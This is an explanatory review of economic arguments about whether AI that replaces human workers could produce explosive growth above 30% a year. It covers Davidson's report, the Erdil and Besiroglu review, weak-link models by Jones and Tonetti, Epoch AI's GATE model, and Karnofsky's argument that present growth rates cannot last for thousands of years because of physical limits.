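The core idea of Davidson's 2021 report is that AI could let money buy more researchers. In his account, extra output led to more people until about 1880, but in rich countries it has since led to richer people instead. If AI could do people's work, extra output could pay for more AI workers, who would produce ideas as the extra people once did. Growth sped up when more output meant more labour, so Davidson expects by default that it would speed up again.

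He illustrates this with a deliberately extreme story in which Google announces robots that can do any human task at a lower cost. The total supply of labour is then the number of people plus the number of robots. Anyone with money can add robots, so labour is once again an input that can be accumulated.

The new loop could run faster than the old one because people take about two decades to raise, while factories can build computers as fast as money and materials allow. Davidson also points out that ideas would improve chips and software, so the same budget could run more AI workers.

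This argument relies on a disputed account of growth before 1880. Davidson gives a second argument that doesn't rely on that account, because it starts from the models economists use to explain growth since 1900.

### AI as a form of capital

In those models, capital alone cannot sustain growth. For example, giving a billion laptops to the workers who would benefit most would raise output, but once there were ten billion laptops, another billion would make little difference because nobody would be free to use them. If AI systems could use laptops as well as people do, building more of both could keep raising output.

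Economists describe how easily machines replace workers by the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which firms increase machinery per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines. The table shows why a value of 1 is the dividing line. It uses a standard formula,

output = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

with labour L fixed at 1 while the amount of machinery K increases. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

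| Machines | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however many machines there are. With an elasticity of 1, output can grow without limit, but output per machine falls towards zero. With an elasticity of 2, output per machine falls, then settles at about a quarter of a unit. From then on, reinvesting a fixed share of output makes the stock of machines grow at a steady rate without any more workers. If better technology keeps raising output per machine, growth accelerates.

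An elasticity above 1 means that some number of machines, perhaps a very large one, can make up for the loss of any worker. This is a weaker requirement than a robot that can do everything a person can. There is little sign that the whole economy has reached this point. If it had, the owners of capital would eventually receive nearly all income, but Davidson puts their share at about 30% for most of the last fifty years and 40% in recent data. The second argument is therefore also about what future AI might do.

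### The condition for accelerating growth

When people do the research, technology A improves each year by

Ȧ = A^φ · R^λ

where R is the number of researchers. As before, φ measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. The exponent λ measures how well extra research effort pays. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at

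λn / (1 − φ)

Bloom and colleagues estimate φ at −2.1 for the whole US economy. With that value, λ at 1 and n at 1% a year, technology grows by 0.32% a year. A richer economy does not change this rate unless its number of researchers also grows faster.

Now suppose machines do all the work in both production and research. Output is Y = AK, where K includes the AI workers. If the economy invests a share s of output, and machines never wear out, capital grows at sY/K, which equals sA. A fixed share of the machines does research, so research effort also grows at sA instead of n. Technology follows with a delay, and its growth rate settles at

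λsA / (2 − φ)

This rate is proportional to the level of technology, so growth is hyperbolic. This holds for any φ below 1, so in this version of the model growth accelerates however hard it is to find ideas.

The result is so strong because nothing in this economy is in fixed supply. Suppose production also needs land, or some other input that nobody can make more of, with a share ρ in production:

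Y = A · K^(1−ρ) · W^ρ

W is the fixed amount of land. A 1% increase in capital now has two effects on the growth rate of capital. It lowers the rate by ρ%, because there is less land per machine. It also means 1% more research, which eventually improves technology by λ/(1−φ)% and raises the rate by the same percentage. Growth therefore accelerates only if

λ / (1 − φ) > ρ

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive an equivalent condition and use a value of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues for its left-hand side. Davidson uses 0.1 for the share of land, so the condition holds by a wide margin. With λ at 1, it holds for any φ above −9, as in Roodman's larger model.

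Ideas still get harder to find in this economy, but research effort grows fast enough to make up for it. At a φ of −2.1, each doubling of technology takes about 8.6 times as much research effort as the last. Research effort takes 216 years to grow that much if the number of human researchers grows by 1% a year, but about 8 years if the number of AI researchers grows by 30% a year. Leaving land aside, the doubled technology then doubles output per machine, so the AI workforce can grow by about 60% a year, and the next 8.6-fold increase takes less than 5 years.

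### How fast growth would be

The condition shows whether growth accelerates, not whether it becomes explosive. With λ at 1, φ at −2.1 and a land share of 0.1, the equations imply a scale effect B of about 0.14, while Roodman's historical estimate is 0.55. For growth to rise from 3% to 30% through this acceleration alone, output would first have to expand nearly four-million-fold, compared with about fiftyfold on Roodman's curve. In the models, explosive growth this century therefore requires a large jump in growth when AI workers first become available, and the size of that jump depends on what an AI worker costs.

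Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the jump in a model with no technological progress at all. The economy invests in ordinary capital and in AI workers, and growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

Hardware that matches the human brain's computing power would cost about $15,000, based on hardware prices and an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At that cost, an economy that saves 20% of its output would just reach 30% growth. This assumes that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

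Growth in this model is very sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. If each one cost $150,000, the same economy would grow by only about 6% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that depreciation is far below 30% a year. If the chips lasted five years, replacing them would cut growth by about 14 percentage points, or almost half. But the model also leaves out falling hardware prices and new technology, both of which would raise growth.

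### Automating only production or only research

AI might replace people in one kind of work long before the other. The table gives Davidson's conditions for acceleration, simplified by setting λ to 1.

| Where AI replaces people | Condition for accelerating growth | Does it hold with φ at −2.1 and a land share of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | φ above 1 | No |
| Production only | No fixed input, or φ above 1 | No |
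| Research only | φ above 0 | No |
| Both | 1/(1−φ) above the land share | Yes |

Growth can still rise a great deal without continuing to accelerate. If AI does all the production, human researchers improve technology by 1% a year, and the land share is 0.1, growth settles at about 10% a year. Without a fixed input, growth accelerates slowly, because its rate doubles only when technology does, about every 70 years. Growth is much higher if the machines themselves improve faster. Davidson reports that in Robin Hanson's 2001 model, where computers double in productivity every two years, growth rises from 4.3% to 45% when computers take over all labour.

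Automating only research does much less in the long run. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) considers an economy where AI does all the research but people still make all the goods. Growth doesn't explode if φ is below zero, which the paper calls a search limit. With φ at −2.1 and a population growing by 1% a year, full automation of research raises the long-run growth of technology from 0.32% to only 0.48% a year. People still limit how much the economy can produce, and therefore how much it can invest in AI researchers.

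They give two reasons why ideas may be getting harder to find, and AI would help with only one. The first is that people may need longer to learn what is already known before they can add to it. An AI that can absorb far more knowledge might avoid this problem. The second is that the easy discoveries may have run out, in which case AI will face the same shortage.

Davidson still expects full automation of research to lead to explosive growth. The reply he finds most convincing is that the AIs doing research could also work on automating production, which would move the economy from the third row of the table to the fourth. He also expects growth to speed up while AI is taking over research, even if the faster growth doesn't last.

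His other reply is that φ may be above zero in the fields that matter most for AI. The estimates are 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software. At 0.8, 1% more research eventually improves hardware by 5%. If the researchers are AI systems running on that hardware, the improvement adds 5% to research effort, which improves the hardware further. This loop can explode even if the rest of the economy does not grow. But the estimates come from a period when human researchers also gained more and better laboratories and factories. They may not apply if computing power grows much faster than everything else that chip research needs.

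### Gradual automation

People have been automating work for two centuries, yet growth in the leading economies hasn't sped up since about 1900. Aghion and colleagues show how this can happen with a model in which production consists of many tasks that are poor substitutes for each other, so the tasks that still need people hold back total output. Each year, machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. Eventually machines do almost everything, yet growth stays constant. In one of their simulations, output grows by about 2% a year and workers still receive around two-thirds of all income, because their few remaining tasks are essential and expensive.

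The same model applies to research. If AI takes over 2% of the remaining research tasks each year and the number of researchers stays the same, the researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as adding researchers. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, effective research effort grows by 4% a year. At a φ of −2.1, technology then grows by 1.3% a year, so growth is permanently higher but does not keep rising.

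For growth to keep accelerating, the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over must increase. Davidson gives an example in which machines take over half of the remaining tasks in the first year, two-thirds in the second and three-quarters in the third, which brings their share of all tasks to 50%, 83% and 96%. Growth can keep rising along this path without automation ever reaching 100%, provided the machines also keep improving.

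Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. Fully automating production causes this if technology improves at a steady rate and no input is fixed. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in Roodman's equation. Fully automating research causes this if φ is above zero.

They also show that a Type II explosion is possible when machines do only part of the work, if the elasticity between tasks is exactly 1 instead of below it. Let α be the share of production tasks that machines do and β the share of research tasks. The condition is

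β / ((1 − α)(1 − φ)) > 1

In their example, α, β and φ are all one half and the left-hand side is 2, so growth explodes. With φ at −2.1, the left-hand side is 0.32, which is too low for growth to explode. Davidson calculates that capital's share would then have to rise from today's 40% to about 75% in both production and research. In an annotated copy of the paper, Charles Jones notes that the last step of the original proof was wrong. The economist Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced another, so the result still holds.

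### Why constant growth needs exact values

A good explanation of why growth stays constant would be a reason to doubt that AI would change growth much. But most such explanations require some parameter to have one exact value. In Paul Romer's 1990 model and others like it, φ must equal 1. Using up the easy discoveries lowers φ, and building on existing knowledge raises it. Davidson sees no reason why these two effects should cancel exactly. He cites a 2007 proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models can produce constant growth only under a "knife-edge" condition of this kind.

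This is a good reason to doubt that constant growth will last forever, but it is weak evidence about this century, because growth can look almost steady for a very long time if φ is close to 1. Suppose φ is 0.9 and the number of researchers is constant. The growth rate then falls by about 7% each time technology doubles. If it starts at 2% a year, it is still 1.4% after five doublings, which take two centuries.

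In *Knife-Edge Conditions in the Modeling of Long-Run Growth Regularities*, Growiec later extended his proof to any regular pattern of growth. A perfectly hyperbolic curve also needs exact assumptions, such as a φ that never changes. The argument therefore weakens confidence in every smooth projection, including projections of explosive growth.

Davidson puts about 75% credence on semi-endogenous models, in which technology grows at λn/(1−φ), as the explanation of recent growth. These models also need an exact condition, that the number of researchers grows exponentially, but Davidson finds it much less arbitrary. The number of births is roughly proportional to the size of the population, and population did grow more or less exponentially in the last century.

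Roodman had objected that US population growth fell while income growth stayed steady. Davidson answers with estimates by John Fernald and Charles Jones that a rising share of people doing research accounts for 58% of growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. Neither can rise forever, so these models predict that growth will slow if people continue to do the research and accelerate if AI takes over both research and production. Davidson acknowledges that the second prediction is untested because modern economies have never been able to produce more workers by investing more.

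The best counterexample to the knife-edge argument is a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto. In this model, research has increasing returns, which would normally make growth explode. But profits attract new firms, which spread the research over more and more products, and just enough firms enter to keep growth constant.

Davidson doubts the model because it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, although many industries have become more concentrated. It also implies that output would become infinite if the government banned new firms. The model may also contain a hidden knife-edge, since Peretto confirmed to Davidson that a small change in how firms' fixed costs rise with technology would end constant growth. Still, the model shows that markets could hold growth steady in a way that other models miss. If they do, AI research might also spread over ever more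 products, and growth would rise less than those models predict.

### What AI would have to be able to do

The models differ on how capable AI would need to be. In models where the elasticity between capital and labour is exactly 1, capital's share must pass a threshold such as 75%. In more general models, AI must raise that elasticity above 1, preferably in both production and research. In the task models, AI must take over a wide range of tasks quickly. Davidson gives most weight to the task models because AI will probably replace people much more easily in some jobs than in others. Their main weakness is that they assume workers move immediately to the tasks that remain.

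He concludes that AI would have to greatly speed up automation across production, research and the adoption of new technology, though it would not have to be a perfect substitute for people. In his summary for general readers, this means replacing people in most jobs, including advanced science, starting companies and running factories. An AI that could only write software or prove theorems would not meet this description, unless it quickly led to AI that could do the rest. The AI would also have to be cheap, since firms have no reason to replace a worker with an equally able AI that costs more.

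## Bottlenecks that could keep growth below 30% a year

In most of these models, AI that could cheaply replace most workers would cause explosive growth. But the models leave out much of what slows a real economy, such as building permits, long experiments and patients who want a human nurse. Davidson's 2021 report answers these objections fairly briefly. Economists have since studied one objection in much more detail, which is that a few tasks machines cannot do might hold back everything else.

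### Essential tasks

Davidson uses a cheese sandwich to explain the problem. If machines make the bread and cheese almost instantly but a person still has to put them together, sandwich production is limited by how fast that person works. Something similar happened to farming. Machines made food cheap, but people wanted only so much of it, so farming shrank to a small part of rich economies and improving it further now adds little to growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of total spending and end up determining how fast the economy grows.

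The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose that all tasks matter equally, that machines take over 90% of them, and that the elasticity is 0.5. Output is then

output = 1 / (0.1/h + 0.9/m)

where h is the amount of each human task and m is the amount of each automated task. Both start at 1, so output starts at 1. If machines do 100 times as much of their tasks, output rises to 9.2. If those tasks become free and unlimited, output rises to 10 and stops there.

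The displaced workers can raise this limit. If they all move to the remaining 10% of tasks, each of those tasks has ten times as many workers, so h rises to 10 and output to 100. More generally, if a share f of tasks still needs people and the elasticity ε is below 1, output can rise by a factor of

(1/f)^(ε/(1−ε)) if workers stay where they are, or (1/f)^(1/(1−ε)) if they move.

The table applies this to the case where 10% of tasks do not improve.

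| Elasticity between tasks | Output if workers stay | Output if workers move | Years of 30% growth needed for the larger rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 215 | 2,154 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 13 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Erdil and Besiroglu use the version in which workers move. They cite US estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between machines and workers. That range is probably too high for the elasticity between tasks, because firms automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

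The larger figures also depend on the assumptions that a former accountant would be as productive in a care home as its existing staff, and that AI labour is unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the US workforce. Chip production would have to expand enormously before the automated tasks became nearly free.

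### A higher level of output or faster growth

The hundredfold rise happens only once. Afterwards, output grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks. But growth can be explosive while the rise lasts. A hundredfold rise averages more than 30% a year if spread over 17 years, but less than 10% if spread over 50.

Davidson illustrates this point with human carers. If nobody ever automates care work, then in the long run most spending goes on carers, and improvements elsewhere hardly matter. But before then, carers may account for a small part of the economy for years while the supply of other goods grows very fast.

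The pattern of automation matters as well as its speed. In a model with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labour and workers who move freely, if machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year, output grows by 2% in the first year and by 4% a year once half the tasks are automated. Growth passes 30% only when about 8% of the tasks are left. If machines instead take over 2% of the *remaining* tasks every year, the steady pattern in Aghion and colleagues' model, growth stays at about 4%. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on the first pattern when they argue that even slow automation would end in very fast growth.

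Davidson also doubts that any essential task will remain impossible to automate for long. As with research, AI could help to automate the remaining tasks, or people could reorganise production to avoid them. He notes that although the economy contains a vast number of essential tasks, none has yet permanently limited productivity. This is good evidence that economies find ways around single obstacles, but they have usually had decades to do so, and explosive growth would leave them far less time.

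### Materials, construction and experiments

An economy growing at 30% a year needs ever more energy, metal and buildings, unless it uses them much more efficiently. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before land or energy ran short, even without better efficiency. That is enough for explosive growth if the transition takes 20 years or less.

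The land estimate is very generous, since using all of it would leave no room for farms or forests. These totals also say little about how fast anyone can build mines, power stations and chip factories. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of AI and the world economy, represents the cost of building quickly with the formula

cost = I + a·I² / (2K)

Here K is the existing stock of capital, I is the amount added in a year, and a measures how hard it is to expand quickly. If a is five years, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 12.5% of the stock's value, while adding 30% costs 52.5%, more than four times as much.

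Erdil and Besiroglu find that construction delays prevent explosive growth only if investment adjusts much more slowly than the rest of the economy grows. China sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years, so they think doubling that peak is achievable, especially with AI to help plan and build.

Experiments are harder to speed up by spending more. Suppose a research project takes two years of thinking and two years of waiting for results. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project still takes two years, so research is only twice as fast. Davidson replies that AI workers could run much faster than people, but this does not shorten the wait. Laboratories could run more experiments at once, which helps when they do not depend on each other's results.

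Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate how often new bottlenecks appear. They reckon the growth rate has risen about thirtyfold, or 1.5 factors of ten, since the farming era, and that one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped responding to output. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before the growth rate rises tenfold again. Their own estimate is much lower, because capital and labour together seem to have high enough returns for growth to accelerate. The 40% figure is based on a single past bottleneck, so it is very weak evidence in either direction.

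### Regulation, slow adoption and human services

Governments could limit the largest training runs, restrict the data that developers use, or require a human in courtrooms and hospitals. Requiring a human has the same effect as machines being unable to do the task. Even without such rules, firms may adopt AI slowly because they have to reorganise their work and find out which tasks they can trust it with.

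Davidson answers that the incentives to remove such obstacles would be huge, and that one country doing so would be enough. The arithmetic supports the second claim. If a country with 1% of world output grows by 50% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%, world growth passes 30% after about 13 years, when that country produces more than half of world output. But the country would need enormous imports of materials and equipment long before then, so other governments could still slow it down.

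Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI regulation to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. They expect strong military and economic reasons to deploy AI, and expect better software and cheaper hardware to make limits on training harder to enforce. They cite Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out from the 1780s on, and Britain had repealed the bans by the 1840s. The example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from foreigners who want it, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict a technology that its own voters fear.

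Some people will also want a human therapist, teacher or priest, however good the machines become. Spectators still watch human chess players, although computers play better. Davidson thinks this preference is unlikely to stop explosive growth by itself, because even one group without it could grow explosively. He adds that spending on human services would have to approach 100% of the economy to prevent explosive growth, and that governments would be unlikely to let their spending on weapons and resources fall to almost nothing.

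Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on a human for 5 to 10% of today's tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between the things people buy is 0.7, output could still rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or more, but at 0.3 it could rise only by a factor of about 27 to 72. That still leaves room for explosive growth, but at 30% a year output would reach the limit in about 13 to 16 years.

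### Growth far outside the observed range

According to Davidson, no country has sustained growth above 10% a year, and the ones that came close were copying technology from richer countries. Many people would rule out 30% for that reason alone. Davidson replies that this reasoning would have misled people in the past. Someone in 5000 BCE who had never seen growth above 0.03% would have ruled out 0.3%, and someone in 1750 would have ruled out 3%.

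He also gives real examples of fast growth. Large economies have grown by 10% a year, so 30% is only three times as fast. People manage firms that grow by 30% a year, and individuals can get used to their wealth rising that quickly. Biological populations can grow even faster, which suggests that nothing in physics stops a complex system from growing at this rate.

These examples show that parts of a system can grow 30% a year, which is less than Davidson needs to show. A fast-growing firm hires workers and buys equipment from the rest of the economy, and a growing population of bacteria feeds on nutrients that are already there. But the world economy has to produce nearly everything it uses, including the machines that make its machines. The historical reply is better because it refutes the claim that growth always stays within its earlier range, though it does not show that growth is likely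 to leave that range this century.

Davidson put the chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth at less than 50%. He admitted that he had "spent very little time thinking about this issue" and that it deserved a research project of its own. Taking all the objections together, he put the chance that robots able to do any human job would lead to explosive growth at more than one in three.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

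The fullest later assessment is a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, published in 2023 and revised in 2024 with support from Open Philanthropy. They give three arguments for explosive growth. One is the feedback between AI workers and ideas, and another is the low cost of adding AI workers. The third is that rapid automation could raise output so much in a few years that growth is explosive for a while, even if it then slows. Only the third allows for tasks that people keep doing, and Erdil and Besiroglu consider it the least robust.

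They then rate nine objections. They consider it "unlikely" that explosive growth will be blocked by regulation, by inputs that nobody can expand quickly, by slow automation, by unreliable AI or by official statistics that fail to record the growth. They consider it "very unlikely" that it will be blocked by research proving harder than expected, by people's preference for human-made goods or by the laws of physics, and they give the same rating to the objection that earlier technologies did not speed up growth.

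Slow automation is one of the objections they take most seriously. Physical work may need far more computing power and data than office work, and robots that can do it may come much later. Even a 10,000-fold rise in output would average only about 12% a year if it took 80 years. They reply that AI forecasts rarely leave such a long gap between the first large economic effects and full automation, and that 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible case.

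The objection about unreliable AI concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If firms cannot trust AI to act unsupervised, people will have to keep checking its work and making the important decisions. If this leaves 25% of tasks to people and the elasticity is one third, output can rise at most eightfold. They accept that this could plausibly prevent explosive growth, though they consider both numbers pessimistic.

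Even if each objection is unlikely to be right, the chance that at least one is right can be high. If five independent objections each had a 15% chance of being right, there would be a 56% chance that at least one was. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent. If large numbers of capable AI systems are good at solving problems, they will overcome most obstacles, and if not, several obstacles may remain at once. The chance that at least one objection is right is therefore lower than it would be if they were independent.

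They conclude that explosive growth is about as likely as not if AI that can do most or all human tasks arrives this century, and that a probability below 20% is unreasonably low. Their estimate is somewhat higher than Davidson's "more than one in three", but both are judgements rather than results from a model.

### Weak links in newer models

The most detailed case for slow growth is *Past Automation and Future A.I*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026). It treats tasks as weak links, meaning that output depends mainly on whichever tasks are scarcest, and sets the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.3. Under this assumption, making software free and unlimited would raise output by less than 1%, since software accounts for only about 2% of the US economy. Cognitive labour accounts for about a third of output, and doing all of it for free would raise output by about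 19%. If the elasticity were 0.5, the gain from software would still be only 2%.

These calculations assume that workers stay in their current tasks. If everything previously used for cognitive work could move to the remaining tasks and be equally productive there, the same formula would give a gain of about 78%. That is much larger but still far too small for lasting explosive growth.

Computing provides some support for this view. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's work. But computers never came close to doing every task, so this is better evidence about partial automation than about AI that could replace nearly everyone.

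Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In the first of their two sets of assumptions, machines keep improving about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they have across American business since 1950. Income in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend, and growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. For about 75 years, the paths are nearly the same whether or not machines can eventually do everything.

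In the second, all machines improve as fast as computers have, about 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, so growth must pass 30% before then. In newer simulations from *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk Jones gave in May 2026, growth on this path reaches 13% by 2040. Jones concludes that "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!"

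So this model delays explosive growth without ruling it out for this century. The dates are very uncertain. The fast path starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual trend, so it is already ahead of the actual economy. On the slow path, Jones and Tonetti calculate that growth would eventually approach 19% a year if human tasks fell towards zero. But by their formula, raising the long-run share of income that goes to machines from 36% to just 38% would make growth rise without limit.

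Their data on past automation are another weakness. They asked ChatGPT to list tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them in different years, which they call a "heroic measurement".

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour remains necessary, even with unlimited computing power, if machines can never do at least one essential physical task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit is the cost of having people check what AI has done. It also cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. By contrast, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

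A scenario model from the AI company Anthropic covers much of the range between them. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and growth reaches 15% a year, half of Davidson's threshold.

### GATE and the limits on investment

GATE gives much faster growth, although it also includes bottlenecks. In the model, spending on AI buys chips and research, which increase computing power. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and the economy reinvests part of the gain. To model bottlenecks, Epoch AI made tasks complement each other, added the cost of building quickly, and let users include an input in fixed supply.

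With its default settings, the model predicted growth of 23% in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls this far too aggressive to be plausible. It describes three optional assumptions that lower the predicted growth: companies receive only part of the benefit of their research and so invest less, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to do, and workers have difficulty moving to new tasks.

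Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* identifies two more reasons for the unrealistic speed. The model assumes that software can replace people in every task without robots, and it immediately puts 20% of world output into AI. Because the model assumes that the last weak links will disappear, its result doesn't refute the weak-link argument. The result shows that costly construction and complementary tasks do not slow growth much if investors are certain that full automation is coming.

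### Where the two sides disagree

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about growth to weak links. Yet Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for a one-off rise has the same exponent as Jones and Tonetti's equation for growth. If the share of income going to machines is constant, that equation is approximately

growth in income per person = improvement of workers + automation rate / (1 − ε)

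The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 67% of tasks in 1950, 45% in 1975, 28% in 2000 and 19% in 2023, which is a steady automation rate of about 1.7% a year. This matches the pattern in which growth stays constant, not the one Erdil and Besiroglu rely on.

Growth of 30% a year requires automation to proceed much faster than it has in the past, especially if the elasticity is low. With an elasticity of 0.3, machines must take over about a sixth of the remaining human tasks every year, ten times the past rate. With an elasticity of 0.7, they must take over about 7% a year, roughly four times the past rate.

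In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects such a break and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that AI has become general enough to learn almost any task and that general-purpose robots will match typical workers around the end of this decade. Some weak links would remain, such as energy, but most would no longer involve human labour. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and caring for a confused dementia patient overnight. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires.

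## The argument from physical limits in the "most important century" essays

Weak links and slow construction might stop growth from rising. In his 2021 essays, Holden Karnofsky starts from a different limit, arguing that even today's growth rate is too high to last another ten thousand years.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky summed up the series in three claims. Humanity could eventually become a stable digital civilisation spread across the galaxy. It could get there very quickly if machines took over the work that advances science and technology. The best available forecasts suggest that AI could do that work this century. Growth models support the claim about speed. The series uses the history of growth more modestly, to answer people who find the whole picture too strange to take seriously.

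Karnofsky was frustrated that nobody had written these ideas down in one place. He also wanted critics, and wrote in *AI Timelines* that if the argument had a fatal flaw, making it better known was the most likely way to find it.

### Why 2% growth cannot last

The argument comes from a blog post by Robin Hanson, the economist behind the theory of growth modes. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, pointed out that the galaxy does not hold enough matter for ten thousand more years of growth at current rates. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky repeats the calculation with growth of only 2% a year, his estimate for the richest economies. Output then doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it has grown by a factor of

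1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Karnofsky calculates the number of atoms in the Milky Way from the highest mass estimate he could find, 4.5 trillion suns, and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom. That gives 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. He also assumes people could use the whole galaxy, although even light could not cross it in 8,200 years.

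Errors in the atom count hardly matter, because ten times as many atoms would allow only 116 more years of growth. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill did a similar calculation for 10,000 years of growth and got 10^19 present-day economies per atom. Karnofsky's atom count would give about 10^16, a thousandfold difference that amounts to about 350 years of growth.

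Output can double about 232 times before it reaches the limit of one present-day world economy per atom. It has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE. The table shows how long 232 doublings take.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Years until one present-day economy per atom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 161,000 |
| 0.5% | 139 years | 32,000 |
| 2% | 35 years | 8,100 |
| 3% | 23 years | 5,400 |
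| 30% | 2.6 years | 610 |
| 100% | 1 year | 232 |

At the slower rates there would be time to leave the galaxy, but doing so would prolong growth very little. Even all the atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80, would allow less than 5,000 more years of growth at 0.5%, and nobody could reach most of them in that time. If people spread out at the speed of light, the volume they can reach grows with the cube of time, so its growth rate after t years is 3/t. After ten thousand years that is only 0.03% a year, and it keeps falling.

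Energy sets an earlier limit. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) reports a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or about tenfold a century. At that rate, solar panels would have to cover all the Earth's land in less than 350 years. People would need the Sun's entire output within about 1,350 years, and the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. But an economy can grow without using more energy. MacAskill notes that the US economy grew by about 50% in twenty years while its energy use stayed flat.

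### What follows for this century

If growth can't continue at its current rate, Karnofsky sees three possibilities. It can slow down and eventually stop (stagnation), speed up until it reaches physical limits (explosion), or end in a catastrophe from which the economy never recovers (collapse).

The present is unusual in all three cases. At most about 82 more centuries can have growth as fast as today's, unless the economy also shrinks for long periods. If civilisation lasts a million years, this century will be among the fastest-growing 1% or so of centuries. Growth is also unusually fast compared with the past. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's figures, which come from Brad De Long's output series, world growth was 0.13% a year around 920, 1% around 1830 and 2.5% around 1900.

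None of this implies that the change will come soon. If the end of present growth were equally likely to fall in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it falling in this one would be about 1.2%, and that includes the chance that growth ends in stagnation or collapse. Readers of the essay often asked why anyone should care now about a limit thousands of years away. Karnofsky answered in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that thinking on that timescale makes people more open to strange futures and better at noticing the ones that might really happen.

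Karnofsky based the date on forecasts of AI, not on the argument about atoms. In his August 2021 essay on the "burden of proof", he gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to automate research would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If such AI arrived, he thought it at least 50% likely that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he gave at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these probabilities, using the 2100 estimate, gives at least a one in three chance that humans would lose their central role and at least a one in six chance of the whole sequence.

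In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the strangeness of the present was supposed to be evidence that transformative AI was coming. Karnofsky said that the central claim was about AI, and that the sections on how strange the present is were "just a response to an objection".

### The Duplicator and digital people

The forecasts estimate when AI might be able to do research. To show why that could make the economy grow explosively, Karnofsky uses an imaginary machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. *The Duplicator* supposes that anybody can walk into the machine and two identical people walk out. Each copy costs something to make but starts with all the original's skills and memories, so extra output could immediately pay for extra workers, which restores the old feedback loop between people and ideas.

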